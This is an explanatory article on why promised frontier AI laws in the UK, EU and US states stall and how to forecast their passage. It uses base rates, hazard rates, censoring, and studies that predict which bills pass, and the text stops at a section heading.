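# Why Announced Frontier AI Laws Stall, and How to Forecast Whether They Will Pass

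## What has been promised and what has been passed

A frontier AI law is a statute that places binding duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models, typically to publish a safety plan, test models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents to a public authority. Politicians took up the idea seriously after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By December 2026 the European Union and three US states had enacted such laws. The US Congress and the United Kingdom had not, although the party that won the UK's 2024 election had promised one. Companies, campaigners and officials plan around such promises, so it helps to know how often they become law, how long that takes and what delays them.

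### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few large developers build. "General-purpose" separates them from software that does one job, such as reading X-rays. British MPs make the same distinction in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The frontier moves, but a statute needs a fixed test, so legislators have mostly settled on the computing power used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with a tenth of that poses "systemic risk", which brings the heaviest duties. The test misses some models that arguably matter. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fall below California's threshold,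 even though US government testing suggests they are far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The state laws also set revenue thresholds. In Illinois, most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

A pledge is a public commitment to legislate that a government, party or legislator makes before any bill exists. Pledges vary greatly in firmness, and the wording is usually the best clue. In its manifesto of 13 June 2024 (Akin, *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI*, 2024), Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" at the frontier. Five weeks later the new government set out its plans in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads at the start of each parliamentary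 session. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the government promises that it "will legislate" on workers' rights and names a bill. In the next sentence, on AI, it undertakes only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and names no bill. The workers' rights bill reached Parliament within three months.

A bill is introduced when it formally enters a legislature. In the EU, this happens when the European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes its proposal. Consultations, white papers and discussion drafts do not count, though governments like to present them as progress. An introduction date can also mislead, since a bill's subject may change later. According to a separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis, SB 53 had existed for months before its author, state senator Scott Wiener, amended it in July 2025 to increase transparency requirements on frontier developers. The Commission's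 original text of the EU AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. Some measures never get their own bill and are instead added to a legislative vehicle, meaning any bill that carries them into law, including one that a government introduced for another purpose.

A bill is enacted when it becomes law, by royal assent, signature or formal adoption. People can easily confuse enactment with the vote that comes before it. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. She had still not acted on it in mid-October, when the Computer & Communications Industry Association published *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). Enactment also differs from application, the date from which companies must comply. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026,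 but it takes effect in January 2027, and many of the duties begin in 2028.

### Why the waits differ in kind

No rule obliges a government to introduce a promised bill by a particular date, or to formally withdraw the pledge if it decides against legislating. Most of what happens between pledge and introduction happens in private. In a September 2026 letter to the chair of the Commons committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the same minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that independent testing before release should not become a legal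 duty. Nobody has formally withdrawn the 2024 pledge.

Forecasters describe a wait like this with a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened yet. If a government has a steady 3% chance each month of introducing the bill it promised, the chance that it still has no bill after 30 months is 0.97<sup>30</sup>, or about 40%, so a wait as long as the British one would be unremarkable. At 10% a month, the chance is about 4%, and the same wait would be good evidence that something had changed.

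Once a bill is introduced, the legislature must usually pass it within the session, often one or two years, or start again. The present US Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed by then lapses. The monthly chance of passage therefore tends to be highest before deadlines, and it falls to zero when the session closes. Forecasters also have much more information after introduction, because sponsors, amendments and committee votes are all on the public record.

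After the final vote, at least in the US states, whether a bill becomes law depends mostly on the governor. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, in September 2024. The wait between enactment and application is the most predictable, because the statute normally sets the date, though legislators can still change it. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May 2026 on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that would change the AI Act, including some of its start dates.

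### The position in December 2026

| Measure | Pledge | Introduction | Enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK frontier AI bill | June 2024 | None | None |
| EU AI Act | July 2019 | April 2021 | May 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Legislator's own bill | January 2025 | September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Legislators' own bill | March 2025 | December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislator's own bill | 2025–26 session | July 2026 |
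| Bills in the US Congress | Members' own bills | Several, including the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | None |

As a candidate for president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen pledged to propose AI legislation within 100 days. The proposal came after 21 months, and adoption took another 37. California and New York each took about nine months from introduction to signature. Illinois then followed the same pattern, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template of definitions and thresholds shared by the three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois went further in one respect, by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

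None of the three state laws began as a government pledge. Any legislator in a US state can file a bill, so the promise and the bill tend to arrive together. In the EU only the Commission can normally propose a law, and in the UK ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, so governments there can make a pledge and put off the harder work of legislating. The table leaves out state bills that failed, such as SB 1047, so it doesn't show that a law is likely to pass when there is no pledge first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, neither of which was among the enacted laws when the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published *Regulating the Frontier* in October 2026.

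The federal executive branch has mostly opposed frontier AI laws. CSIS, a think tank, says the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Before signing SB 315, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass anything similar, the Daily Herald reported.

### Why a pledge might stall

Political scientists studied stalled promises long before AI regulation was proposed, and they commonly start from the premise that a government faces more problems than it can handle. Jennings, Bevan and John, in *The Agenda of British Government*, coded every speech that opened a normal session of the UK Parliament from 1911 to 2008 and found that the speeches averaged about 44 sentences to cover a year's priorities, including foreign policy. They suggest that the speech may bind a government to its plans by making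 them public. If so, the commitment is strongest where the wording is definite, and the 2024 sentence on AI was not definite. That sentence was gone by May 2026, when the government announced 37 bills and AI legislation was "conspicuously absent", according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, set out the multiple streams account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transport. He argued that problems, proposals and politics develop more or less independently. People come to see some condition as a problem through statistics or a disaster. Specialists draft and redraft proposals, often for years and often with no particular problem in view, and the ones that look workable and affordable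 survive. Politics changes with elections, new ministers and shifts in public mood. A law becomes likely only when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window is short, and somebody with time and standing (a "policy entrepreneur") has to be there to connect the three.

On Kingdon's account, a pledge stalls because at least one of the three is missing. An election can create political will without producing a text, which fits the British case in 2024 rather well. Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* noted at the time that neither the speech nor the briefing notes explained what the law would contain. Outsiders have since supplied some of the detail. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced development,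 and the Commons committee has identified ten gaps in the UK's framework, with recommendations for each. Kingdon's account therefore implies that a law has better odds at the next policy window than at the last one, provided ministers still want it. It also implies that laws that passed had a worked-out text in circulation before the event that led to their passage.

The theory's weakness is that once a bill has failed, anyone can find a stream that was missing. To test the theory fairly, a forecaster has to record a judgement of the state of the problem, the proposal and the politics before the outcome is known.

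In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out to explain why policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes a lot at once. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. Part of the cause is limited attention. A cabinet or congressional leadership can deal seriously with only a few subjects at a time, and leaves the rest to specialists and interest groups who are mostly content with things as they are. The other part is institutional friction, the difficulty that rules such as committee stages, second chambers, vetoes and supermajority requirements add to any decision.

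In a simple model of friction, pressure for a law builds from month to month, and the legislature does nothing until the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 30 and an ordinary month adds 1, the law passes in month 30, after 29 months in which nothing seems to happen. A scandal that adds 20 in month 2 brings the total to 22, and the legislature still does nothing. The same scandal in month 12 brings the total to 32, and the law passes at once. If pressure fades between shocks, as public attention tends to, the total may never reach the threshold.

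The evidence for the pattern comes largely from budgets. When Jones, Baumgartner and their colleagues plotted annual percentage changes in US federal spending by category, they found far more tiny and huge changes than a normal distribution would produce, and fewer moderate ones. Jennings and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar pattern in the British speeches from 1940 to 2005, with long stability alongside sudden jumps. However, budgets and speeches are not statutes, and a pattern across hundreds of changes does not show when the next one will happen.

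If friction is what stalls a promised law, the quiet period should be long and look the same whether or not the law will eventually pass. Modest increases in salience, the attention an issue gets compared with others, should produce no visible change. When action comes, it is likely to be fast and may go further than the original promise. Places with more obstacles to passing laws should take longer to act, so Congress will probably trail the states.

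The remaining idea is that particular people control the delay. Herbert Döring, comparing West European parliaments in the 1990s, treated floor time as a scarce resource and found that the British government's control over it was among the tightest. In a 2006 essay, Gary Cox argued that if every member had an equal right to the floor, business would jam because anyone could talk or propose without limit. He argued that every real legislature therefore gives a few office-holders special powers over the timetable, including the power to keep a bill off the floor. Cox and Mathew McCubbins had earlier argued that leaders in the US House of Representatives use this power against bills that most of their own party oppose, even when a majority of the whole House would vote yes.

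If Döring and Cox are right, a pledge stalls because the people who control the legislative timetable would rather use the time for something else. A finished text and public support matter only so far as they influence those people. This differs from Kingdon's account, in which a ready proposal improves the odds whoever wrote it. It would also make amending a bill already in progress attractive, since that takes far less time than passing a new one. The British government tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents on 19 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment was to a cyber security bill introduced in November 2025 with UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*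 (2026) reported that the bill was due back in the House of Lords on 7 December.

All of these accounts work best when the government still wants the law. Reynolds objected in December 2026 because he feared that a British statute would cut off the country's access to frontier models, not because of time or drafting. From outside, it is hard to tell a government that has run out of time from one that has changed its mind, since neither produces a bill. They should respond differently when a backbencher proposes an amendment that does what ministers promised. Ministers who lack only time have every reason to accept it, while ministers who no longer want the law will whip their MPs against it.

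## Define the outcome and start from base rates

A forecaster cannot score the claim that "an AI bill is coming" because too many events would fit it, from a draft that ministers publish for comment to a clause on deepfakes in a policing bill. The claim has to become a question with a deadline, which people who disagree about AI policy would still answer the same way once the deadline has passed. For the British pledge, one such question is whether a bill requiring developers of frontier AI to test their models, publish safety information or report serious incidents will have received royal assent by 31 December 2028.

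### Duties, deadlines and the start of the clock

"Requires" excludes an Act that only lets ministers write rules later. Such Acts are common. One bill in the government's 2024 programme, for example, gave ministers powers to update product regulation, with most of the detail to come afterwards. A forecaster could reasonably count an AI Act like this, but needs to decide before estimating a probability, because an Act that settles less is probably easier to pass and deserves a higher one. "Developers of frontier AI" excludes laws on hiring software or fake images. In the United States it also excludes a federal law that only overrides state laws on the same subject (preemption). Newspapers would probably call that a federal AI law, although it would leave developers with fewer duties than before.

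The starting point changes the answer as much as the deadline does. The EU AI Act took 58 months from the pledge but 37 from the proposal, and SB 53 took nine months from introduction but about two from the July amendments. Published averages for EU laws are measured from the proposal, so they aren't directly comparable with the British wait, which is measured from a manifesto.

### Measures that pass inside other bills

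The question above asks about "an Act" and does not mention an AI bill. That wording matters most in the US Congress. In the 1960s Senator Abraham Ribicoff's bill to give the federal government much stronger powers over vehicle safety stalled in committee. Early the next year the committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, introduced his own bill with much of the same language. He steered it into law, but anyone following only Ribicoff's bill would have recorded a failure.

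In LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, three political scientists summarise their own research. For the main study, *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson (2019) looked for "hitchhikers", bills that fail under their own number but become law as provisions of another bill. Using a method similar to plagiarism detection, a program compared the text of bills that did not pass with the text of laws from the same Congress and flagged close matches. Over two decades of lawmaking, about half of the bills that became law did so as hitchhikers. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

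The same researchers' round numbers are that members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress and about 300 become law, or 3%. If hitchhikers are as numerous as stand-alone laws, the true rate is nearer 6%. That is probably still too low, because the researchers counted only whole bills that passed inside another bill in the same Congress. They also found that sponsors of successful hitchhikers were much more likely to be in the minority party or to hold no leadership post, so the adjustment is largest for bills that otherwise look least likely to pass.

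More Senate bills now become law as part of other laws. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, followed the roughly 550 Senate bills per Congress that got past the committee stage. In 2017–18, 24% of them became law on their own and another 7% inside other laws. By 2021–22, the figures were 29% and 18%. A forecaster who counted only stand-alone laws would have put the 2021–22 success rate at 29% when it was 47%.

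A measure attached to a larger bill depends on that bill passing, though. In December 2024, congressional leaders added unrelated measures on health care, investment in China and a stadium in Washington to a stopgap spending bill of nearly 1,550 pages, as Axios reported in *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). That version collapsed, and most of the added measures failed with it.

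A forecast question tied to a named bill can also make the opposite mistake, because the bill can pass after losing its original subject. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law of about 900 pages, began as seven pages on mortgage help for service personnel. Asking whether a law puts duties on frontier AI developers avoids both errors. Britain's pending cyber security bill would then count only if an amendment added those duties.

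### How to count promises that are still pending

At a steady hazard of 3% a month, the chance that a promised bill appears within 24 months is 1 − 0.97<sup>24</sup>, about 52%. Adding 3% twenty-four times gives 72%, which is too high because each month's 3% applies only to pledges that have not yet produced a bill.

Hazards are seldom constant, but a forecaster can still multiply the chances of no bill in each month. Suppose the hazard is 1% in each of 20 ordinary months and then 10% in each of four months around a new legislative programme. The chance of no bill is 0.99<sup>20</sup> × 0.90<sup>4</sup>, about 54%, so the chance of a bill is 46%. A steady 2.5% hazard over the same 24 months gives almost the same total. After the first 20 months, however, the steady hazard gives a 40% chance that a bill would already have appeared, and the uneven one gives 18%. If bills mostly arrive with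 new programmes, a year without a bill between programmes is therefore weak evidence that ministers have lost interest.

You can estimate a hazard from past cases by dividing the number of events by the total time that all the cases spent waiting. In an invented example, forecasters track ten pledges for two years. Governments introduce bills for four of them, after 6, 10, 15 and 20 months, and drop one after 12 months. The other five are still pending at month 24. The waiting time adds up to 183 months, so the hazard of introduction is 4 ÷ 183, or 2.2% a month. That is one bill for every 46 months of waiting. Averaging only the four pledges that led to bills would give a wait of 13 months, because it leaves out the time the other six spent waiting.

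Statisticians call the five pending cases censored because observation stopped at 24 months, before the full length of the wait was known. Counting them as failures understates the eventual success rate, and dropping them makes the process look much faster than it is. The first mistake can occur in real counts. When Axios wrote about the 118th Congress on 30 December 2024, four days before it ended, the total looked far behind that of the 112th Congress, which had passed more than 270 bills. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* gives a final count of 275 for the 118th, presumably because the president kept signing bills into January. That is still low by recent standards, but much less of an outlier than the December total suggested.

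Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that handles such data, is easy to misapply. In *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, Golub (2007) re-examined four studies of how fast the EU legislates and judged the conclusions of all four unreliable because of serious errors in method. A forecaster with a few dozen cases should settle for rough monthly rates.

Some pledges and bills end in a way that makes passing a law impossible, or at least unnecessary. A governor can veto a bill, as Newsom did with SB 1047. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Elections end bills too. Before the 2024 British election, Parliament had two days to finish its business, and any bill it had not passed by then would fall (Osborne Clarke, 2024). Governments sometimes get what they wanted without a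 law. The British government's 2024 legislative programme included a bill to establish a National Wealth Fund, but ministers created the fund that October by renaming the UK Infrastructure Bank.

A government may abandon its pledge before it introduces a bill, and this competing risk lowers the forecast even when the hazard of introduction stays the same. Suppose the monthly hazard is 3% for introduction and 2% for abandonment. The chance that neither has happened after 24 months is 0.95<sup>24</sup>, about 29%. Introductions make up three-fifths of the remaining 71%, so the chance of a bill is about 42%, compared with 52% without the risk of abandonment. However long the period, the chance never rises above 60%, whereas without that risk it would approach 100%.

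An introduced bill must still pass. Suppose that takes nine months and nine in ten introduced bills succeed. To become law within 24 months, a bill must then be introduced in the first 15. If the chance of introduction is 3% a month, ignoring abandonment, the chance of introduction by month 15 is 37%. Multiplying by nine-tenths gives about a 33% chance of an Act within 24 months, compared with a 52% chance of a bill.

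A bill that dies can also come back. According to the Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?*, the incoming Labour government took up four bills that its predecessor had introduced but not finished, on football, smoking, renting and arbitration. All four were law by the end of April 2026, but a question about whether one of the original bills would pass would have closed as "no" in May 2024. Labour chose these four because it wanted them, so they can't be used to estimate the chances of the bills it left behind.

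### What happens to announced bills

The same Institute for Government explainer counts 40 bills in the 2024 King's Speech and its accompanying notes, the highest number since 2005. Four were planned only as drafts. Of the 40 bills, 30 (75%) received royal assent, based on matching them to the 64 Acts of the 2024–26 session in Parallel Parliament's *Acts of Parliament currently before Parliament*. Excluding the drafts, which could not have become law in that form, the figure is 30 of 36, or 83%.

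Ministers had introduced five of the other six, and Campbell (2026), the Leader of the House of Commons, listed those five among the carried-over bills in May. The sixth, the National Wealth Fund bill, was the only one of the 36 full bills announced that had not reached Parliament by the end of the session. For the announced bills that passed and have an introduction date on Parallel Parliament, the median time from introduction to royal assent was about nine months. The range was from under two months, for a short bill on budget forecasts, to 18 months, for the bill removing hereditary peers from the House of Lords.

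The 75% also depends on when the bills are counted. In January 2026, LabourList's *How much progress has Labour made on its King's Speech commitments?* (2026) reported that 21 of the 40 announced bills had become law. Nine more followed by the end of April. Six of those nine received royal assent on 29 April, the last day of the session, according to UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* (2026). A constant hazard describes this pattern poorly but is still useful for comparing sessions of different lengths.

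The Institute for Government (2016) reported that 13 of the around 26 bills in the 2015 Queen's Speech, or 50%, became law by the end of the session, which lasted about a year. The 2024–26 session lasted 21 months (Institute for Government, *Ten things we learned from the King's Speech 2026*, 2026). The pass rates for the two sessions imply similar monthly hazards of 5.6% and 6.4%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the extra nine months.

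The 2022 programme did worse. Fowler (2023), in *What is the state of the Government's legislative programme*, found that 45% of the 31 Queen's Speech bills that ministers had introduced were law after 14 months. That figure excludes promised bills that ministers never introduced, including those on higher education, modern slavery and transport. The Institute for Government counts 38 bills in the speech, which lowers the rate to about 37%, or roughly 3% a month. It was a bad period, with three prime ministers in two months.

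Fowler also found that 80% of the government bills not in the speech were law by then. Those bills included the routine finance and supply bills that Parliament passes every year, and ministers had introduced several of the announced bills only since March, so this doesn't mean that being in the speech harms a bill.

### Longer records of promises kept

These counts cover three sessions. *Keeping party programmes on track* (Bevan, John and Jennings, 2011) covers a much longer period, comparing the speeches that open each session with the Acts that Parliament passed from 1911 to 2008. It sorted both by policy topic, using one coding scheme, and found that the attention a topic received in the speech carried through into legislation. This link strengthened over time under Conservative governments and weakened under Labour and other governments.

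The Labour result is only a small reason for caution about the AI pledge, because the data stop in 2008 and the study measures topics rather than individual promises. A government that announced one technology bill and passed a different one would count as consistent. The finding supports treating a mention in the speech as informative, but it does not give the probability that a particular promise becomes law.

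Research on election pledges comes closer. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed, Naurin and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that went on to govern were much more likely to see their pledges fulfilled than parties that did not, and the rates were highest for parties governing alone, as Labour does. That is encouraging for the 2024 manifesto promise, but many pledges need only a budget decision or a ministerial order, which is easier than passing a new statute. The study also judged pledges over a whole term of office, so its findings are compatible with years of delay. If 80% of pledges were fulfilled within five years, and each outstanding pledge had the same chance of being fulfilled every month, 46% would still be outstanding after 29 months, which is about how long the British pledge had waited by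 December 2026.

### Durations in the EU and passage rates in the United States

The usual figures for EU laws measure how long they took to pass. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, laws agreed at first reading in the 2019–24 parliamentary term took an average of 17 months, and those that needed a second reading took 39. The averages in the previous term were 18 and 39 months. *Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi, 2025) found an average of 586 days, or about 19 months, for 968 proposals that became law between 2010 and 2021. About 85% of them finished at first reading. The AI Act also finished at first reading but took more than twice the first-reading average, for reasons tied to the EU timetable.

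All these averages cover only proposals that passed, so they leave out any that the Commission withdrew or that are still in the Council after six years. Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi sorted the laws by year of signature for a related reason. Among recent proposals, only the quick ones have finished, so sorting by starting year would make the EU seem to be speeding up. The 17-month figure can help forecast how long a proposal will take if it passes at first reading, but not whether it will pass.

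In the US Congress, by contrast, members introduce many bills and few become law. LegiScan counts 19,315 measures introduced in the 118th Congress, of which 275, or 1.4%, became law. In the 117th the rate was 2.0%. These totals include resolutions that were never meant to become law, so the rate for bills alone is slightly higher. Members now introduce far more measures than they did a decade ago, but the number of laws has not kept up. The 113th Congress passed 297 of 10,639 measures, or 2.8%. The present Congress had passed 140 of 19,835 by early November 2026, with two months left.

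State legislatures pass a larger share of their AI bills than Congress passes of all its bills. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) uses a Vanderbilt University database to count 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025. Governors had signed 219 of them, or 21%, by 11 August. Many of the signed bills only set up task forces or allocated money. In a narrower tracker of bills that would govern private companies' use of AI across the board, 6 of 56, or 11%, had passed by July.

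Winters and Weiland make a censoring error by treating the other 846 bills as dead. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still pending on 11 August, and both became law later that year.

| Comparison group | Enacted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bills in the 2015 Queen's Speech, after about 12 months | 13 of about 26 | 50% |
| Bills in the 2022 Queen's Speech, after 14 months | 14 of 38 | 37% |
| Bills in the 2024 King's Speech, after 21 months | 30 of 40 | 75% |
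| The same, without drafts | 30 of 36 | 83% |
| All measures in the 118th US Congress | 275 of 19,315 | 1.4% |
| US Senate bills past committee, 2021–22, including hitchhikers | about 260 of 550 | 47% |
| State AI bills in 2025, to August | 219 of 1,065 | 21% |
| State bills on private-sector AI in general, to July 2025 | 6 of 56 | 11% |

### Which rate fits a frontier AI pledge

The 83% base rate for ordinary King's Speech bills is the wrong starting point for the British AI pledge. The speech included the pledge, but none of the 40 bills listed was an AI bill, an omission that Pinsent Masons (2024) called unexpected. Ministers introduced 35 of the 36 full bills on the list within the session, but the AI pledge still has no bill after 29 months, which also suggests that 83% is too high.

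A government can introduce a bill that was not on the list at any time, and the bill follows the same procedure as the others, according to the Hansard Society. Of the 56 bills the government introduced in 2022–23 up to July 2023, the Society counted 25 that had not been announced. But routine finance and supply bills inflate that count, and a frontier AI bill is not routine.

A closer match is the set of promises that ministers made in 2024 without committing to a full bill. Just before the next speech, Full Fact's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) identified six pledges still waiting for legislation, on energy independence, conversion practices, race and disability equality, ticket resale, the retirement of peers, and gender recognition. Two of them were also among the four bills that the government had promised in draft. Adding the other two drafts, on audit and leasehold reform, brings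 the total to eight.

Campbell's list for the new session contains full bills for two of the eight, energy independence and leasehold, and draft bills for another two, on conversion practices and ticket touts. The other four are missing, as is AI. So a soft promise had about a 25% chance of reaching the next programme as a full bill. With only eight cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%. Full Fact also chose its six because they were worth watching, which may have raised the rate.

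The figure can still be converted into a monthly hazard of introduction. If a soft promise has a 25% chance of producing a bill each time a government sets out a programme, and programmes come every 12 to 21 months, the hazard is between 1.4% and 2.4%. That gives a 28% to 44% chance of a bill within 24 months, without allowing for ministers abandoning the idea. The AI pledge was left out of one programme that included other soft promises, so the lower half of the range seems more likely.

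A promised law that stalls can still pass later. The 2023 King's Speech included Martyn's Law, which requires venues to prepare for terrorist attacks, but the Conservative government never introduced it. Labour listed it again in 2024, and Parliament passed it in April 2025. However, this took a change of government, and both main parties wanted the law.

For a bill in the US Congress, there is no pledge to assess, so the natural starting point is the 1% to 3% of all measures that become law, roughly doubled to allow for bills enacted as part of other legislation. For bills that have cleared a Senate committee, the recent rate is between 31% and 47%. Knowing that a bill has cleared committee changes the forecast more than almost any argument about AI could, so it's worth checking the bill's status first.

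For state frontier AI laws, the 21% rate for all AI bills is too high because it includes bills that create task forces, which are much easier to pass than duties on large companies. The 11% rate for general private-sector bills is a better starting point, though it also comes from an unfinished year. If SB 53 and the RAISE Act were both on that tracker, counting them as successes raises the rate to 8 of 56, or 14%.

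## Check which features of a bill predict passage

A base rate gives every bill in a group the same chance, but a committee chair's bill to renew an expiring programme is far more likely to pass than a protest bill from a junior member of the minority party. Political scientists and computer scientists have measured such differences using large collections of past bills. Nearly all of these bills come from US legislatures, so the results apply most directly to Congress and the states. They offer little help with the British pledge until there is a bill to examine.

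### Why accuracy is the wrong score

Nay (2017), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, counted 68,863 bills in Congress from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513, or 3.6%, became law. Someone who predicted that every bill would fail would have been right about 96% of the time without learning anything about any particular bill.

A useful model can be less accurate than always predicting "fail". Suppose 40 of 1,000 bills pass, and a model flags 32 of those 40 along with 96 of the 960 that fail. The model makes 104 mistakes, so its accuracy is about 90%, while always predicting "fail" is 96% accurate. But 25% of the flagged bills pass, compared with fewer than 1% of the rest.

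Researchers therefore prefer scores that don't reward predicting the same outcome for every bill. Balanced accuracy averages the share of passing bills that the model gets right (80% in the example) and the share of failing bills that it gets right (90%), which gives 85%. Always predicting "fail" gives 50%. The other common score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen bill that passed above a randomly chosen bill that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

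A high score on either measure doesn't mean that a flagged bill will probably pass. In the example, three-quarters of the flagged bills still fail. The Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, measures how accurate the probabilities are, which neither of these measures does. Using only what was available at introduction, Nay's model had a Brier score of 0.029, a modest improvement on the base rate's 0.035 (lower is better).

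### What a forecaster can see at introduction

The best-documented predictor is whether the bill's sponsor belongs to the majority party. *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012) covers 51,762 bills from the US House of Representatives between 1993 and early 2011. Committees sent 13% of them on to the full House. In each of the nine Congresses, bills from majority-party sponsors were two to five times as likely to get out of committee as bills from other sponsors.

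The gap probably overstates the majority party's advantage, because the data count bills enacted as part of other bills as failures, and many of those come from the minority party. Nay's data seem to have the same problem, since they include 2,513 laws over seven Congresses, or about 360 per Congress, which is roughly the number of bills that pass under their own names.

A bill also does better when its sponsor sits on the committee considering it, especially if the sponsor belongs to the majority party. Yano and colleagues estimated how each committee member would vote on a bill from that member's past votes on bills with similar wording. Adding the chair's estimated vote to their model cut its error rate from 11.8% to 10.8%, while using the whole committee's estimated votes instead cut it to 10.9%. The chair's view of the bill is therefore the most useful single thing to find out about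 a committee.

The overall test used bills from 1993 to 2008 to predict the fate of 6,571 bills in the next Congress. Predicting that every bill would die was wrong 12.6% of the time. A model using sponsor and committee features was wrong 11.8% of the time, and adding the bills' wording reduced the error to 9.6%. With the wording, the model identified 314 of the 828 survivors, up from 119, but still missed more than 500. It also wrongly predicted that 120 bills would survive, so 72% of the bills it expected to survive did, compared with 13% of all bills.

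The words that counted in a bill's favor are mostly signs of minor legislation. "Designate" and "located" tend to appear in the titles of bills that name a federal building, and "interior" and "resources" may point to small land transfers. "Energy" and "security" counted against a bill. Yano and colleagues suggest that members sponsor many such bills to take a position and hardly expect them to pass.

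So the wording mostly separates modest bills from ambitious ones, and a frontier AI bill is ambitious by definition. Its sponsors can still change how much it requires. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) reports that state lawmakers moved away from sweeping AI frameworks that year and towards narrower rules based on transparency. SB 53, which became law after SB 1047 failed, fits that description.

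The largest study of state bills is *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018). It uses about a million bills from all 50 states and Washington, DC, to predict "floor action", meaning that a bill passed its first chamber or at least got a recorded vote there. In the average state 41% of bills get that far, so floor action is a much lower hurdle than enactment.

| Information available to the model | Accuracy |
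|---|---|
| None (always guess the commoner outcome in that state) | 68% |
| Title and short description | 73% |
| Sponsors | 76% |
| Committee and other procedural details | 81% |
| All of the above | 86% |
| All of the above, plus events after introduction | 94% |

Accuracy is less misleading here because the outcomes are more evenly split, but the test was easier in another way. Nay and Yano both used earlier Congresses to predict outcomes in later ones. Eidelman and colleagues held out a tenth of the bills at a time, so their models could learn from other bills in the same session, which a real forecaster cannot do.

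The features that best predicted passage varied widely between states. Whether a sponsor sat on the bill's committee was among the twenty most informative features in 33 legislatures, and New York and Illinois were among the ten where it ranked highest. In models that used only sponsor information, bipartisan sponsorship reached the top twenty in just 11 legislatures. It ranked in the top five in Missouri and Virginia but below 200th in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. The number of sponsors reached the top twenty in 20 legislatures, including Illinois.

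*Describing the Data*, an online guide to research on state legislatures, reports that bipartisan bills pass at higher rates where one party controls the whole legislature than where control is split. A more likely explanation than extra votes from the other party is that bipartisan bills tend to be uncontroversial and a united legislature can pass any bill more easily. If those extra votes were the reason, the rates should be higher under split control, since a party with full control rarely needs them.

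Eidelman and colleagues also included whether a bill had a companion, a matching bill in the other chamber, as a feature in their models. Their main rankings omit that feature, so it is unclear how much it helps predict passage on its own. The RAISE Act had a companion, but many bills that fail also have one.

None of these features would have distinguished SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, from SB 53, which he signed. The same majority-party senator sponsored both, so a model based only on sponsors and committees would have given them similar odds. In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act had a Republican sponsor in a Republican Senate and a Democratic cosponsor, but it was still not law more than a year later.

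### What shows up only later

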